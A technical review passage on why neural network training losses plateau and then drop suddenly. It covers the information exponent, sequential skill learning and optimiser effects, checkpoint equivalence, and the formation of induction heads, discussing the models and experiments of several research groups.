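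The evidence is weaker for higher degrees. The researchers did not simulate cubic targets because the necessary $\varepsilon$ would have made the runs too long. They proved the predicted times only for a simplified model that learns one degree at a time, and the full sequence is a conjecture. They also found that the network never learns the degree-$k$ part of the target if $\sigma_k=0$, and that the proposed order fails if the target's constant and linear coefficients are both zero.

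A lazy network trained on the same target would also learn one degree after another, so its plateaus would have the same heights, 0.72 and 0.22. The two networks would also compute the same function on each plateau. Their timing would differ, because the lazy network takes a time of order $d^l$ to learn degree $l$, while the times above do not depend on $d$.

### The information exponent

A plateau can also occur because the target provides almost no signal to a randomly initialised unit. This kind of plateau does not require similar units, since it can occur even in a network with a single hidden unit.

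Let $\omega$ be the unit's alignment with the target direction, and let $k$ be the lowest degree above zero in the target's Hermite expansion. Early in training,

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt} \propto \omega^{k-1}.$$

A random start in $d$ dimensions gives an alignment of $\omega\approx1/\sqrt d$. If $k=1$, the alignment grows at a steady rate from the beginning. If $k=2$, it grows exponentially and becomes large after a time proportional to $\tfrac12\ln d$. For $k\ge3$, that time is proportional to $d^{(k-2)/2}/(k-2)$. With $d=10{,}000$ and a proportionality constant of 1, the waiting times for $k=2$, 3 and 4 are about 4.6, 100 and 5,000.

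Theorists call $k$ the information exponent. Noise from individual examples limits the learning rate, so the number of examples needed grows faster with $d$ than these times suggest. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) summarises a theorem by Ben Arous and colleagues showing that gradient descent on fresh examples needs about $d^{\max(1,k-1)}$ of them, up to logarithmic factors. For $d=10{,}000$, that is $10^4$ examples when $k$ is 1 or 2, $10^8$ when $k=3$, and $10^{12}$ when $k=4$.

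This fits the findings of Berthier and colleagues. Their proposed order requires a target with a linear part, so the exponent is 1 and a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough. Once the linear part has given the units some alignment, the higher degrees no longer have to start from an alignment of $1/\sqrt d$, so the cubic part of such a target can be learned far sooner than a purely cubic target.

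Zhou and colleagues explain that correlations among the inputs can lower the exponent's effective value, so it does not depend on the target alone. The predictions also do not apply to training that reuses examples, which can help a network learn directions with an exponent above 2. Repeating a run with the same examples shown several times would test whether a plateau comes from this limit on learning from fresh data.

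### Measurements that separate the explanations

The explanations predict different responses to changes in the network or the task. The table assumes gradient flow, except that time in the first column of predictions is the number of examples per input.

| Change | Similar hidden units | Linear network | Lazy network | Layers with different speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More inputs $d$ | plateau lengthens as $\log d$ | no effect if singular values and starting strengths stay fixed | time for degree $l$ grows as $d^l$ | no effect on the times |
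| Smaller starting values | longer plateau if the units start more alike | longer plateau if the layers start weaker | network may leave the lazy regime | later linear step if output weights start more alike |
| Only one output | plateau remains | one drop, if inputs are whitened | steps remain | steps remain |
| Faster second layer | not applicable, since output weights are fixed | all modes speed up by nearly the same factor | rates change, but the powers of $d$ do not | steps separate further |

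The loss and the outputs are often not enough to tell the theories apart, so it helps to look at the hidden layer or intervene on it. In the two-unit example with $r_0=10^{-12}$ and $\eta=0.1$, moving the units apart until $r=10^{-3}$ at the start of the plateau would shorten the plateau from about 4,200 examples per input to about 1,050, but would immediately change the loss by only about a ten-millionth.

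Freezing the input weights during a plateau is another useful test. A wide lazy network could still learn the remaining parts of the target through its output weights, although at different rates. The two-unit network would stop learning. In the model of Berthier and colleagues, the network could fit only the constant if the input weights were frozen at the start.

The lazy explanation conflicts with the others because it requires the hidden features to stay nearly fixed during training, while the others require them to change substantially. Either kind can be correct for the same architecture, depending on the initial weights. In a wide network with $m$ hidden units, initial output weights of order $1/\sqrt m$ lead to the lazy regime, while weights of order $1/m$ allow the features to change. The other explanations all involve a small hidden quantity that grows while the loss is nearly flat,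 and they differ mainly in which quantity grows and what determines its growth rate.

### Plateaus in wide networks with wide targets

A single run can combine features of several explanations. Zhou and colleagues studied student and teacher networks with the same number of hidden units, $k$, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs, $d$. As in Saad and Solla's model, the output weights are fixed and every training example is new. For activation functions with both linear and quadratic parts, the student learns the linear part of the teacher's function after about $d$ steps and the quadratic part after about $d^2$. If the activation function also has higher-degree parts, the loss then plateaus until individual student units align with individual teacher units.

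In this plateau, unlike the one in the two-unit example, the student units differ from one another. Each has small, random-looking overlaps with all the teacher units, and the overlaps follow a bell curve. The student's weight matrix matches the teacher's only up to a rotation that mixes the hidden units, so the linear and quadratic parts of the function are correct but the higher-degree parts are not.

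On the plateau, the student computes the same function that a kernel method would learn from about $d^2$ examples. The drops in loss at $d$ and $d^2$ examples also match the lazy explanation, although the student's features have changed. At the next drop, the student's higher-degree parts improve together as the units specialise, whereas a lazy network would learn the cubic part by itself after about $d^3$ examples.

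The timing of that drop is less informative. Let $r$ be the lowest degree above 2 in the Hermite expansion of the activation function, which is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. Zhou and colleagues estimate that specialisation takes a number of steps proportional to

$$\frac{k^{1+r/2}}{(\log k)^{(r-2)/2}} \quad\text{at a fixed learning rate,}\qquad \frac{k^r}{(\log k)^{r-2}} \quad\text{at the largest rate the noise allows.}$$

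The second formula uses a learning rate that shrinks as the network grows. At a fixed rate of 0.1, simulated networks with up to 560 hidden units and an equal number of inputs closely followed the first formula. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the quadratic part, once learned, constrains the weights, which suppresses much of the noise.

The first formula gives $k^3/\log k$ for ReLU at a fixed learning rate, and the second gives the same for tanh at the largest allowed rate. Since $d$ is proportional to $k$, both differ from the lazy network's $d^3$ only by a logarithm, which would be hard to detect over a realistic range of sizes. The overlaps between student and teacher units distinguish specialisation from lazy learning. When the student specialises, some overlaps separate from the bell curve and become large, while in a lazy network they would all stay small.

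## Skills learned one after another

A network that trains on several skills at once often learns them in sequence. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network on two sparse parity tasks, each of which requires the network to report whether a few bits in a string contain an odd number of ones, without being told which bits matter. The second task appeared a tenth as often as the first, so its gradient was about ten times weaker. The network took only about twice as long to learn the second task, rather than the ten times as long that the weaker gradient would suggest, and it improved rapidly on that task only after it had finished learning the first. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect.

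### Rarity and dependence

The same pattern can occur when all tasks are equally common. In a second experiment, the inputs had 32 bits and the three tasks were the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The network began to learn the third task right after it had finished learning the first two. This may be because four-bit parity is harder and has a weaker gradient at first, or because the network builds on what it has already learned.

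To separate these explanations, Liu and colleagues replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally hard but unrelated to the first two tasks. The network learned it much later, so the first two tasks must have helped with the original third task, though it is less clear how. A two-layer network produces its answers to the first two tasks only at the output, so it can't use them to compute the third. It may instead reuse hidden units that already respond to bits 1 to 4. One could test this by making the first two tasks the parity of bits 1–3 and the parity of bits 2–4. These involve the same four bits, but no combination of their answers gives the parity of all four.

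Either rarity or dependence can therefore produce the same sequence of curves. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked simple tasks in nine language models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The tasks emerged in a consistent order across families, and composite tasks emerged after their components. But a composite task may also be rarer or harder than its components, so the order alone doesn't show that a model builds one skill from another.

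### The Geometry, Resource and Domino models

Liu and colleagues propose three models of skill learning, each simpler than the last. In the Geometry model, each skill $i$ corresponds to a direction $t_i$ in the space of weights $\theta$, and the skill level is the distance moved along it:

$$s_i = (\theta-\theta_0)\cdot t_i, \qquad L = \sum_i p_i(1-s_i)^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $p_i$ is the frequency of skill $i$. The model discards the architecture and the content of the tasks, so it can't explain why one parity is harder than another. It keeps the individual weights, the optimiser and the noise from small batches.

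The Resource model discards the weights and their directions as well. It follows only the unlearned part of each skill, $u_i=1-s_i$:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_iu_i}{\sum_jp_ju_j+N_0}.$$

$\eta$ is an effective learning rate. The fraction is the share of each update that goes to skill $i$, and the constant $N_0$ accounts for updates that benefit no skill.

The Domino model is the limit in which $N_0=0$ and each skill is far more common than the next. The network then learns one skill at a time at constant speed, taking time $1/\eta$ for each. The model retains the order of the skill frequencies but ignores their values and any overlap between skills.

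If all skills start at zero, the Resource equation makes $u_i^{1/p_i}$ the same number $C$ for every skill, and $C$ falls from 1 towards 0 during training. Liu and colleagues confirmed in simulations that this holds approximately in the Geometry model. Their result is not evidence that skills compete for updates, because plotting one skill against another would give the same curve with or without competition. The equation's denominator is the same for every skill, so it changes how fast the network moves along its path but not the path itself. Gradient flow in the Geometry model, with perpendicular directions, gives $u_i=e^{-2p_it}$, which also makes $u_i^{1/p_i}$ the same for every skill.

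### What the constant $N_0$ absorbs

The Resource equation has a simple solution for the timing:

$$\eta t = \sum_js_j + N_0\ln\frac1C.$$

The first term is the total skill acquired so far, and the second is the time lost to wasted updates. With frequencies of 1 and 0.1 and $N_0=0$, the rarer skill takes 1.5 times as long as the common one to reach 99%. The ratio is 2.0 at $N_0=0.02$, 3.6 at $N_0=0.1$ and 8.1 at $N_0=1$. It approaches 10 as $N_0$ grows, because the equation then approaches ordinary gradient flow with learning rate $\eta/N_0$. In that limit, the curves determine only $\eta/N_0$, not $\eta$ and $N_0$ separately.

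Liu and colleagues simulated the Geometry model under many settings and could always find a value of $N_0$ that gave similar curves. The fitted value rose with higher learning rates, added gradient noise and smaller batches, and it could also change with Adam's settings. It stayed the same when they changed the distribution of frequencies or raised the number of tasks from 10 to 100. $N_0$ is therefore a good summary of the optimisation, but a high fitted value could come from a high learning rate, noisy gradients or small batches, and one would have to vary these separately to find out which was responsible.

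$N_0$ can also absorb an error in the equation. Suppose that an optimiser moves every weight by the same small amount, using only the sign of its gradient. With many weights, random directions and no batch noise, the Geometry model then follows

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\kappa\,\frac{p_iu_i}{\sqrt{\sum_jp_j^2u_j^2}},$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The denominator is a root of summed squares instead of a sum. For frequencies of 1 and 0.1, this equation gives a time ratio of 1.55, compared with 1.46 for the Resource model with $N_0=0$. Setting $N_0$ to about 0.003 would hide the difference, even though no noise is present.

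The model is even more flexible when skills depend on each other. For the third parity task, Liu and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by $(1-u_1)^\gamma(1-u_2)^\gamma$, which is meant to stay small until the first two skills are complete. But with their stated value, $\gamma=0.01$, the factor reaches 0.91 when the first two skills are only 1% complete, so it would cause almost no delay. A much larger exponent would be needed. For the unrelated third task, a constant frequency parameter of 0.0045 matched only the first 2,000 steps, and they raised it to 0.08 for the rest. With this much freedom, a good fit is weak evidence of which skills depend on which. Liu and colleagues say that inferring the dependencies and frequencies from training curves is extremely challenging and that they have not solved it.

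### Why the optimiser matters

How the optimiser combines the gradients determines whether a rare skill is delayed by a constant or in proportion to $1/p$. Plain gradient descent adds them, so skills with perpendicular gradients do not interfere. Sign descent, the optimiser described above, uses only the sign of the sum at each weight. If the common skill has a much larger gradient, it sets nearly all the signs, and the rare skill makes little progress until that gradient has almost vanished.

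Liu and colleagues compared the optimisers in a Geometry model with 1,000 weights and two skills. Under plain gradient descent, the learning time of the second skill grew roughly as $1/p_2$. Under sign descent, the second skill's learning time levelled off at about twice the first's, however rare the second skill was. Adam, which becomes sign descent when its averaging is switched off, fell between the two and did not give a robust Domino effect. This weakens the explanation of the original observation, which came from a parity network they had trained with Adam.

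The effect also depends on how the skills are laid out across the weights. One experiment used a loss with four quadratic terms of strengths 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Sign descent reduced all four at the same pace when each term depended on a single weight, but one after another when each weight contributed to all four terms. Plain gradient descent gave the same curves in both cases. The Resource and Domino models can't represent this difference because they contain no weights.

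A related experiment tested the role of shared weights in real networks. The task was to square two numbers, one of which was zero 99% of the time. Across 100 random seeds, ordinary networks trained with Adam clearly learned to square the other number first. Networks with a separate part for each number did not show this order, even though the frequencies were the same. This is better evidence for interference than a fitted curve is, but splitting the network also stops the two tasks from sharing useful hidden units.

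*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies the same two optimisers in a linear model that predicts each word from the previous one. In ordinary text, the $k$-th most common word appears with frequency roughly proportional to $1/k$. With a vocabulary of $d$ words, plain gradient descent then needs a number of steps nearly proportional to $d$ to reach a small error, while sign descent needs about $\sqrt d$. When frequencies fall faster than $1/k$, sign descent scales worse with vocabulary size than gradient descent.

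Their model shows that sign descent can help with rare items without any Domino effect. Each weight concerns only one pair of words, so a common word can't determine the sign of a rare word's update. A speed-up from sign descent therefore doesn't establish that skills were competing before.

### One constant for five parity skills

In a similar task, plain stochastic gradient descent gave delays close to $1/p$. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units on five parity skills. Part of the input indicated which skill to use, and each skill depended on three of the 32 remaining bits. The frequency of the $k$-th skill was proportional to $k^{-1.6}$.

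Their model is

$$f = \sum_ka_kb_kg_k,$$

where $g_k$ gives the correct parity for skill $k$ and is zero when the input calls for another skill. Training changes only the weights $a_k$ and $b_k$. Their product follows the logistic curve of a balanced two-layer linear network, at a rate proportional to the skill's frequency.

A real network also has to discover which bits matter, so it takes longer to learn. Nam and colleagues represented this delay by multiplying the learning rate in the model by a constant. A value of 1/22 matched a network trained on a single skill, and they used the same value to predict all five skills in the larger task. The model predicted that the second to fifth skills would take 3.0, 5.8, 9.2 and 13 times as long to learn as the first. The real skills emerged at close to the predicted times, which is a much stronger test of the model than fitting five separate curves.

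The test result is good evidence that the skills barely interacted and that each skill's learning time was inversely proportional to its frequency. It is weaker evidence for a product of two weights, because any model in which every skill follows the same curve as a function of frequency multiplied by time would predict the same relative delays. The model also has the parity functions built in, and one can't infer from the constant 1/22 how the network found them.

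The shape of the curves gives more information about the mechanism. The real network took longer to finish learning the skills than the model predicted. Nam and colleagues attribute this to several hidden units contributing to each parity and learning at different rates, which makes each skill curve a sum of several S-curves. They demonstrated this in a network with three hidden units, where the slowest unit produced the long tail. Recording each hidden unit's contribution can therefore reveal structure that cannot be seen from the single constant.

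Nam and colleagues' results are compatible with the much shorter delay that Liu and colleagues observed, because the two groups used different optimisers. Training the five-skill network with sign descent would directly test whether the optimiser explains the difference. If it does, the fifth skill should take much less than 13 times as long to learn as the first.

### Staggered S-curves in a smooth total loss

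The total loss is the sum of the skill losses, weighted by frequency. Suppose that there are very many skills, with frequencies proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that each takes a time proportional to $1/p_k$ to learn. By time $T$, the network has learned roughly the first $T^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ skills. The remaining loss is the combined frequency of all the later ones, so

$$L(T) \propto T^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}.$$

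The first few steps may still be visible. With $\alpha=0.6$ and skills that start at 0.1% of their final strength, the logistic model completes 95% of the first skill before the second reaches 5%. But by the time the third reaches 5%, the second is only about two-thirds complete. Later skills overlap more, and each contributes less. The tenth skill accounts for only about 6% of the loss that remains when the first nine are complete, so its sudden improvement is hard to see in the total loss.

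Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a similar result for two-layer networks that must learn the relevant directions. The target is a sum of functions that each depend on one direction of Gaussian inputs, with the $k$-th function weighted in proportion to $k^{-\beta}$, where $\beta>1/2$. All the functions have an information exponent above 2, so the network learns each direction abruptly after a long plateau. It learns the $k$-th direction after a time proportional to $k^\beta$, ignoring logarithms, and the total loss falls as $t^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta}$ until the network runs out of hidden units. With $\beta=1$, for example, the loss falls as $1/t$.

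The proof by Ren and colleagues requires the directions to be perpendicular, and their number can grow only as a small power of the input dimension. Within those limits, it goes further than the model of Nam and colleagues, because it allows hidden units to be drawn to several directions at once and derives the separation between skills instead of assuming it.

A smooth total loss can also come from skills whose individual curves aren't S-shaped. Nam and colleagues replaced the product $a_kb_k$ in their model with a single weight. Each skill then improves exponentially from the start, with no plateau, but the total loss has the same exponent. As with deep linear networks of different depths, the two versions can be distinguished by the curves of individual skills but not by the exponent.

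The exponent doesn't determine the delays between skills either. If every skill took the same additional time to learn, as in the Domino model, the loss would fall as $T^{-\alpha}$. An observed exponent of 0.375 could therefore come from delays proportional to $1/p$ with $\alpha=0.6$, or from constant delays with $\alpha=0.375$. Liu and colleagues measured the exponent in real networks trained on 500 parity tasks with known frequencies. The exponent depended on Adam's settings, and with the best-performing settings it tended to lie between the two predictions.

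When the tasks are known, a researcher can measure each skill separately and settle these questions. In language modelling, nobody has a complete list of the skills or their frequencies. Researchers can use test tasks to see when a model acquires particular abilities, but they don't know how much of the total loss those abilities account for.

### Similar checkpoints with different futures

In the Resource model, when all skills start at zero, the single number $C$ determines every skill level, and the total loss determines $C$. The model therefore predicts that two runs with the same loss, frequencies, learning rate and $N_0$ will develop identically from then on.

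Wang (2026), in *Training, learning and inference*, tested whether familiar measurements were enough to predict later abilities in thirteen runs of nanoGPT, a small language-model codebase. Wang matched states from different runs by loss, accuracy, training step, margin on individual answers or final-layer normalisation gain, separately and in combination. None of these was enough, because matched states could still have different abilities later. Some abilities also declined after forming and then recovered. Skills can only grow in the basic Resource model, but they can decline in the version where skill directions overlap.

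The matching experiment provides limited evidence because Wang does not state how close two states had to be to count as a match, how many pairs were compared or how many diverged. Wang kept the pairs that diverged as counterexamples, which can show that such pairs exist but not how common they are. Some pairs might also have diverged because they were imperfectly matched and small differences grew during training. The normalisation gain is a set of scaling factors in one layer, so the experiment doesn't test whether the weight norm is sufficient. The matching alone also doesn't show how much training from a single state would vary with different random batches.

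*Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics* (2026) gives a simpler reason why these measurements can't, in general, determine how training will continue: the next stage also depends on the optimiser's running averages, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data. For example, resetting Adam's running averages at a checkpoint (a saved training state) leaves the loss, accuracy and weight norm unchanged but alters the next update. It is still uncertain how much such hidden differences matter in ordinary runs.

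In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) measured this more carefully in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. Truong chose 114 checkpoints by a fixed rule based on weight norm and training loss. From each one, Truong tripled the weight decay for 200 steps and compared the test loss after 500 steps with an otherwise identical run's. Truong used three repetitions with different batches to measure how much of the response was due to chance. The reliability was 0.934, so repetitions from one checkpoint differed much less than responses from different checkpoints.

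Truong then looked for internal measurements that could identify checkpoints with the same response. Fifteen descriptors of the weights, hidden activations and optimiser predicted differences within a run that weight norm and loss did not explain. They were much less useful for matching checkpoints across runs. Adding them appeared to improve the matches by 16.1%, but 30% of controls that shuffled their additional information between runs did at least as well. A set of variables can therefore describe the progress of one run without identifying equivalent states in another.

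## The sudden loss drop when transformers learn in context

For most language model skills, nobody knows the circuit, so a fitted equation can't be compared with the network's internal workings. Copying from earlier text is an exception, because researchers have traced its circuit and seen it form at a sudden drop in the loss. Several small models of that drop give different explanations for the plateau before it.

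### Induction heads and the bump in the loss curve

A model learns in context when it uses information in its input to make better predictions, without any change to its weights. If a story mentions "Zorah Quill" once, the model can predict "Quill" the next time "Zorah" appears, even if the name never occurred in its training data.

A transformer can do this with two attention heads. An attention head lets each token (a word or piece of a word) collect information from earlier tokens. The head scores each earlier token, then uses a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1, to set how much it takes from each. In one layer, a previous-token head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Quill" is marked as following "Zorah". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Zorah" gives a high score to the token with that mark and raises the predicted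 probability that "Quill" comes next.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked induction heads to a small bump in the loss curves of language models, where the loss falls more steeply than just before or after. In models with at least two layers, the bump came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed over the same period. The paper's measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed neither the bump nor much in-context learning.

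The losses on individual tokens were more informative than the average loss. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model got worse during the bump at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice before. This is the kind of error we would expect from a model that had learned to copy earlier text, and a general improvement in language modelling would not explain it.

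Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that a single head could match on the previous token. With this change, one-layer models learned in context, and deeper models did so earlier in training. This is better evidence that the circuit produces in-context learning than the timing alone, but it doesn't explain why the loss drops suddenly.

### Three strengths and a cliff

Several reduced models describe the circuit by the strength of each step. Let $p$ be the first head's preference for the previous token, $m$ the second head's preference for a token with a matching record, and $c$ how strongly the output layer turns the copied information into an answer.

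Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, followed by a classifier. Each training sequence had $N=8$ item-label pairs and a final item to label, with $M=32$ possible labels. Accuracy first rose slowly as the network learned to guess among the eight labels in the context, and then jumped to nearly 100%.

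Reddy's reduced loss is

$$L = \ln\bigl(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(M-N)e^{-z'}\bigr),$$

$$z = \frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2N}\,c, \qquad z' = \frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}\,c, \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^p}{e^p+N}.$$

The fraction in $y$ is the share of a label's attention that goes to the item before it. The fraction in $z'$ is the share of the final item's attention that goes to the correct label.

If all three strengths start at zero, only $c$ has a nonzero gradient at first, because raising it helps the network guess among the labels in the context. While $y$ stays near zero, this can lower the loss from $\ln 32\approx3.47$ only as far as $\ln 8\approx2.08$. As $c$ grows, $m$ and $p$ begin to receive gradients. They act through nested exponentials, so training soon reaches a steep part of the loss landscape, which Reddy calls a cliff. The formula reproduces the slow phase and the drop, although Reddy compared only the shapes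 of the curves and did not fit constants to the network's loss.

Changing the task gave a better test of the formula. If every label appears in the context ($M=N$), guessing among the context's labels is no better than guessing among all labels, and the gradient on $c$ also vanishes at the start. The formula then predicts that training can reach either the in-context solution or a poor minimum, depending on small initial differences. Reddy tested this in the full network, which learned the in-context solution reliably when $M>N$ but not when $M=N$.

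The loss in this formula depends on $p$ and $m$ only through $y$. With $N=8$, $y=5$ if the first layer puts half its attention on the previous token and $m=10$, or if it puts 90% there and $m\approx5.6$. The loss at that moment is the same in both cases, but the attention patterns distinguish them. Reddy recorded these patterns and found that attention to the previous token and to the correct label both rose when the loss dropped, while attention to the context's labels as a group rose earlier.

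This order suggested that the network had to learn to attend to labels before it could form the circuit. Reddy tested this in a small model that replaced the two attention layers with three adjustable numbers but kept the trained classifier. When Reddy fixed the number for general attention to labels at zero, the circuit formed in the same way, so the small model did not need to learn general attention to labels first.

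### Nineteen parameters, of which three suffice

Reddy chose the variables by hand. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives its variables from the training rule for a similar task, in which items and labels are random vectors of dimension $D$. The transformer has $28D^2$ weights and stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to the input.

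They assumed that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the data vectors does not change their distribution. Rotations then leave the average gradient unchanged too. Every rotation leaves a matrix unchanged only if it is a multiple of the identity. Each block of weights can therefore change only by such a multiple, or by a multiple of one fixed matrix that links the positions of an item and its label, so nineteen numbers describe the whole network throughout training, whatever the value of $D$.

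Sixteen of these numbers stayed comparatively small, while the other three, $p$, $m$ and $c$, became large as the loss fell. Muşat and colleagues then trained the network again with only these three free to change. The loss and the three numbers followed nearly the same curves as before, with the drop slightly earlier.

The researchers picked the three parameters because they were large at the end of training. The experiment could still have failed, since a parameter that ends near zero might have helped the circuit form and then faded. The result rules this out for their task and architecture, so the three strengths are sufficient for both the final solution and the drop.

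Using these three parameters and some further assumptions about the data, Muşat and colleagues proved that $c$ emerges first, then $m$, then $p$. The output layer can learn early because even uniform attention returns an average that includes the correct label. This signal shrinks as $1/N$, so $c$ takes time proportional to $N$ to emerge. The second head relies on the trace of each item that an untrained first layer passes on. That trace also shrinks as $1/N$, so the gradient on $m$ is of order $1/N^2$, and $m$ and $p$ take time proportional to $N^2$. Simulations at different context lengths matched these results.

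### A slow drift in two dimensions

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied sequences from ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. When the training data included many different chains, the network first predicted each state from its frequency in the sequence so far. The loss stayed near the level this method gives, then fell abruptly when an induction head began to track which states had followed the current one.

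By using the symmetry between states, Gibson and colleagues reduced the attention and output parameters to eight, plus biases for relative position. Two quantities, equivalent to $p$ and $m$, dominated the drop. Near the plateau they obey

$$\frac{dm}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} \approx \frac{F}{3N},$$

where $N$ is now the sequence length, $H_N = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$ is close to $\ln N$, and $I$ and $F$ are positive constants that depend on the chains.

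A rougher calculation, which replaces sums by their averages, leaves only the product $mp$ and makes the plateau a saddle. The more careful calculation finds small statistical biases that push both variables towards the circuit. For example, a state is slightly more likely than average to recur after two steps, which favours attention to the previous state. The plateau lasts until this slow drift brings the variables to about 1, where the softmaxes create a cliff in the loss. In the two-layer networks with similar hidden units, by contrast, the plateau's length depends on how small the initial differences are.

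To test the explanation, the researchers resampled the second-to-last state in each sequence, which removes the direct bias on $p$ but preserves the longer-range statistics. As the theory predicts, $p$ then grew as $t^2$ instead of $t$. This difference would barely show in a nearly flat loss, so the test required recording $p$ itself. The predicted duration, proportional to $N/\ln N$ when the network predicts only the last state, also held in a transformer closer to the standard design. More elaborate optimisers and position encodings introduced effects that the theory does not account for.

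### Plateaus without an induction head

Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, solved the learning dynamics of a network with a single attention head and no softmax. Each input sequence contains $N$ examples $(x_i, Wx_i)$ and a new $x$, and the network must predict $Wx$. The matrix $W$ varies between sequences, so the network has to infer it from the examples. A one-layer network cannot form an induction circuit, so it instead uses an average of the products of the example inputs and outputs.

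Mainali and Teixeira assumed that the input covariance and every $W$ share the same perpendicular directions. Each direction is then an independent mode. If $a$ is the product of its two weights and $s$ is its input variance, a balanced start gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2\eta P s^2\,a\,(1-a\,s_\infty), \qquad s_\infty = \frac{(N+1)s+S}{N},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $P$ the number of different matrices used in training, and $S$ the sum of the variances. This is the logistic equation again. A mode with half the variance of another waits about four times as long, ignoring logarithms, and the loss has a plateau while the slower mode waits. The predicted loss closely matched simulations without any fitted constants.

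The loss is a constant plus one term for each mode, proportional to $(1-as_\infty)^2$. An ordinary two-layer linear network trained on one fixed regression can have exactly the same loss curve if its input variances and targets match the speed and size of each term and noise in its targets adds the constant. That network cannot learn in context, so the loss curve is not enough to tell whether in-context learning has occurred. Testing each trained network on examples from a new $W$ would distinguish the two.

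The researchers also looked for similar stages in attention-only transformers with softmax. They measured how evenly the singular values of the weight matrices were spread, and in models with two to four layers this measure dipped around the time in-context learning appeared. This suggests that some directions in the weights develop before others. An induction circuit whose parts emerge in sequence could produce the same pattern, so the dip doesn't favour the linear model's explanation.

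### What the timing can show

These models predict different effects of a longer context on the wait. Doubling the context from $N=64$ to $N=128$ should make the wait about four times as long according to Muşat and colleagues, and about 1.7 times as long in the setting of Gibson and colleagues. In the linear transformer, the wait should hardly change. All three predictions can be correct because the models describe different tasks.

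*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measured the plateau before the loss drops on a task like that of Muşat and colleagues, in which the network recalls the partner of an item from a list of pairs. The plateau's length was fitted by $0.55\,V^{0.79}N^{2.25}$ for $V$ different tokens and $N$ pairs, with $R^2=0.982$. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the plateau about 4.8 times as long, fairly close to the factor of 4 in the quadratic prediction. The theory has no counterpart to $V$ because its items are random vectors, not entries in a fixed vocabulary.

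Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, point out that such timing laws cannot distinguish a true phase transition, in which one solution replaces another discontinuously, from a fast but smooth change. They analysed a single attention layer that had to copy the previous token and calculated the most probable attention pattern for a given number of training examples. With softmax, the pattern jumped from nearly uniform attention to copying at about 300 examples, whereas the copying pattern developed gradually without softmax. Networks trained with Adam behaved similarly.

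The first step of the circuit can therefore appear abruptly without any interaction between layers. But this abrupt change occurs as the amount of data varies, not over training time, so it doesn't replace the other explanations of a drop within one run.

### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested which parts of a two-layer attention-only transformer cause the plateau. They used a method they call clamping, which fixes some parts at their correct behaviour from the start of training. The model was given two labelled images and had to label a third from one of the same two classes. Before the loss dropped, its accuracy stayed at 50%, the rate expected from guessing between the two labels. The clamping experiments used a single head in the second layer.

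| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar plateau and drop |
| Whole first layer | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |
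| First layer and copying | Matching | Closer to exponential |

The second row shows that a measurement correlated with the drop can mislead. Researchers often track the circuit by measuring attention to the previous token, which rises at the drop. Yet supplying this attention perfectly from the start barely changed the curve. The plateau shortened when several parts were in place and largely disappeared when only one was left to learn.

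Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose output is a product of three learned vectors. Like three balanced layers of a linear network, its loss plateaus when all three start small. Holding one vector fixed shortens the plateau, and holding two fixed makes the loss fall exponentially. The clamping results agree with this pattern, but the researchers did not fit the product model to them.

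The results also don't rule out Reddy's cliff. Suppose every label appears in the context, the first layer is perfect, $c$ is fixed at 20 and only $m$ can change. With two pairs in the context, gradient flow on Reddy's formula lowers the loss fastest at the start, as in the product model. With eight pairs, the loss falls about twice as fast halfway through its drop as at the start. Repeating the last clamp in the table with a longer context could therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

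Clamping also showed why different tasks had different delays. More image classes slowed only the matching step, while more labels slowed only the copying step. Either change delayed the loss drop in the full network, so you could not tell from the loss curve alone which step was responsible.

Removing part of a trained network doesn't show whether that part affected how fast the network learned. In a network with eight second-layer heads, Singh and colleagues could remove any one except the strongest with almost no loss of accuracy, and removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about 1%. But when they trained networks with only one of these heads, the loss drop came later, so the extra heads had sped up learning.

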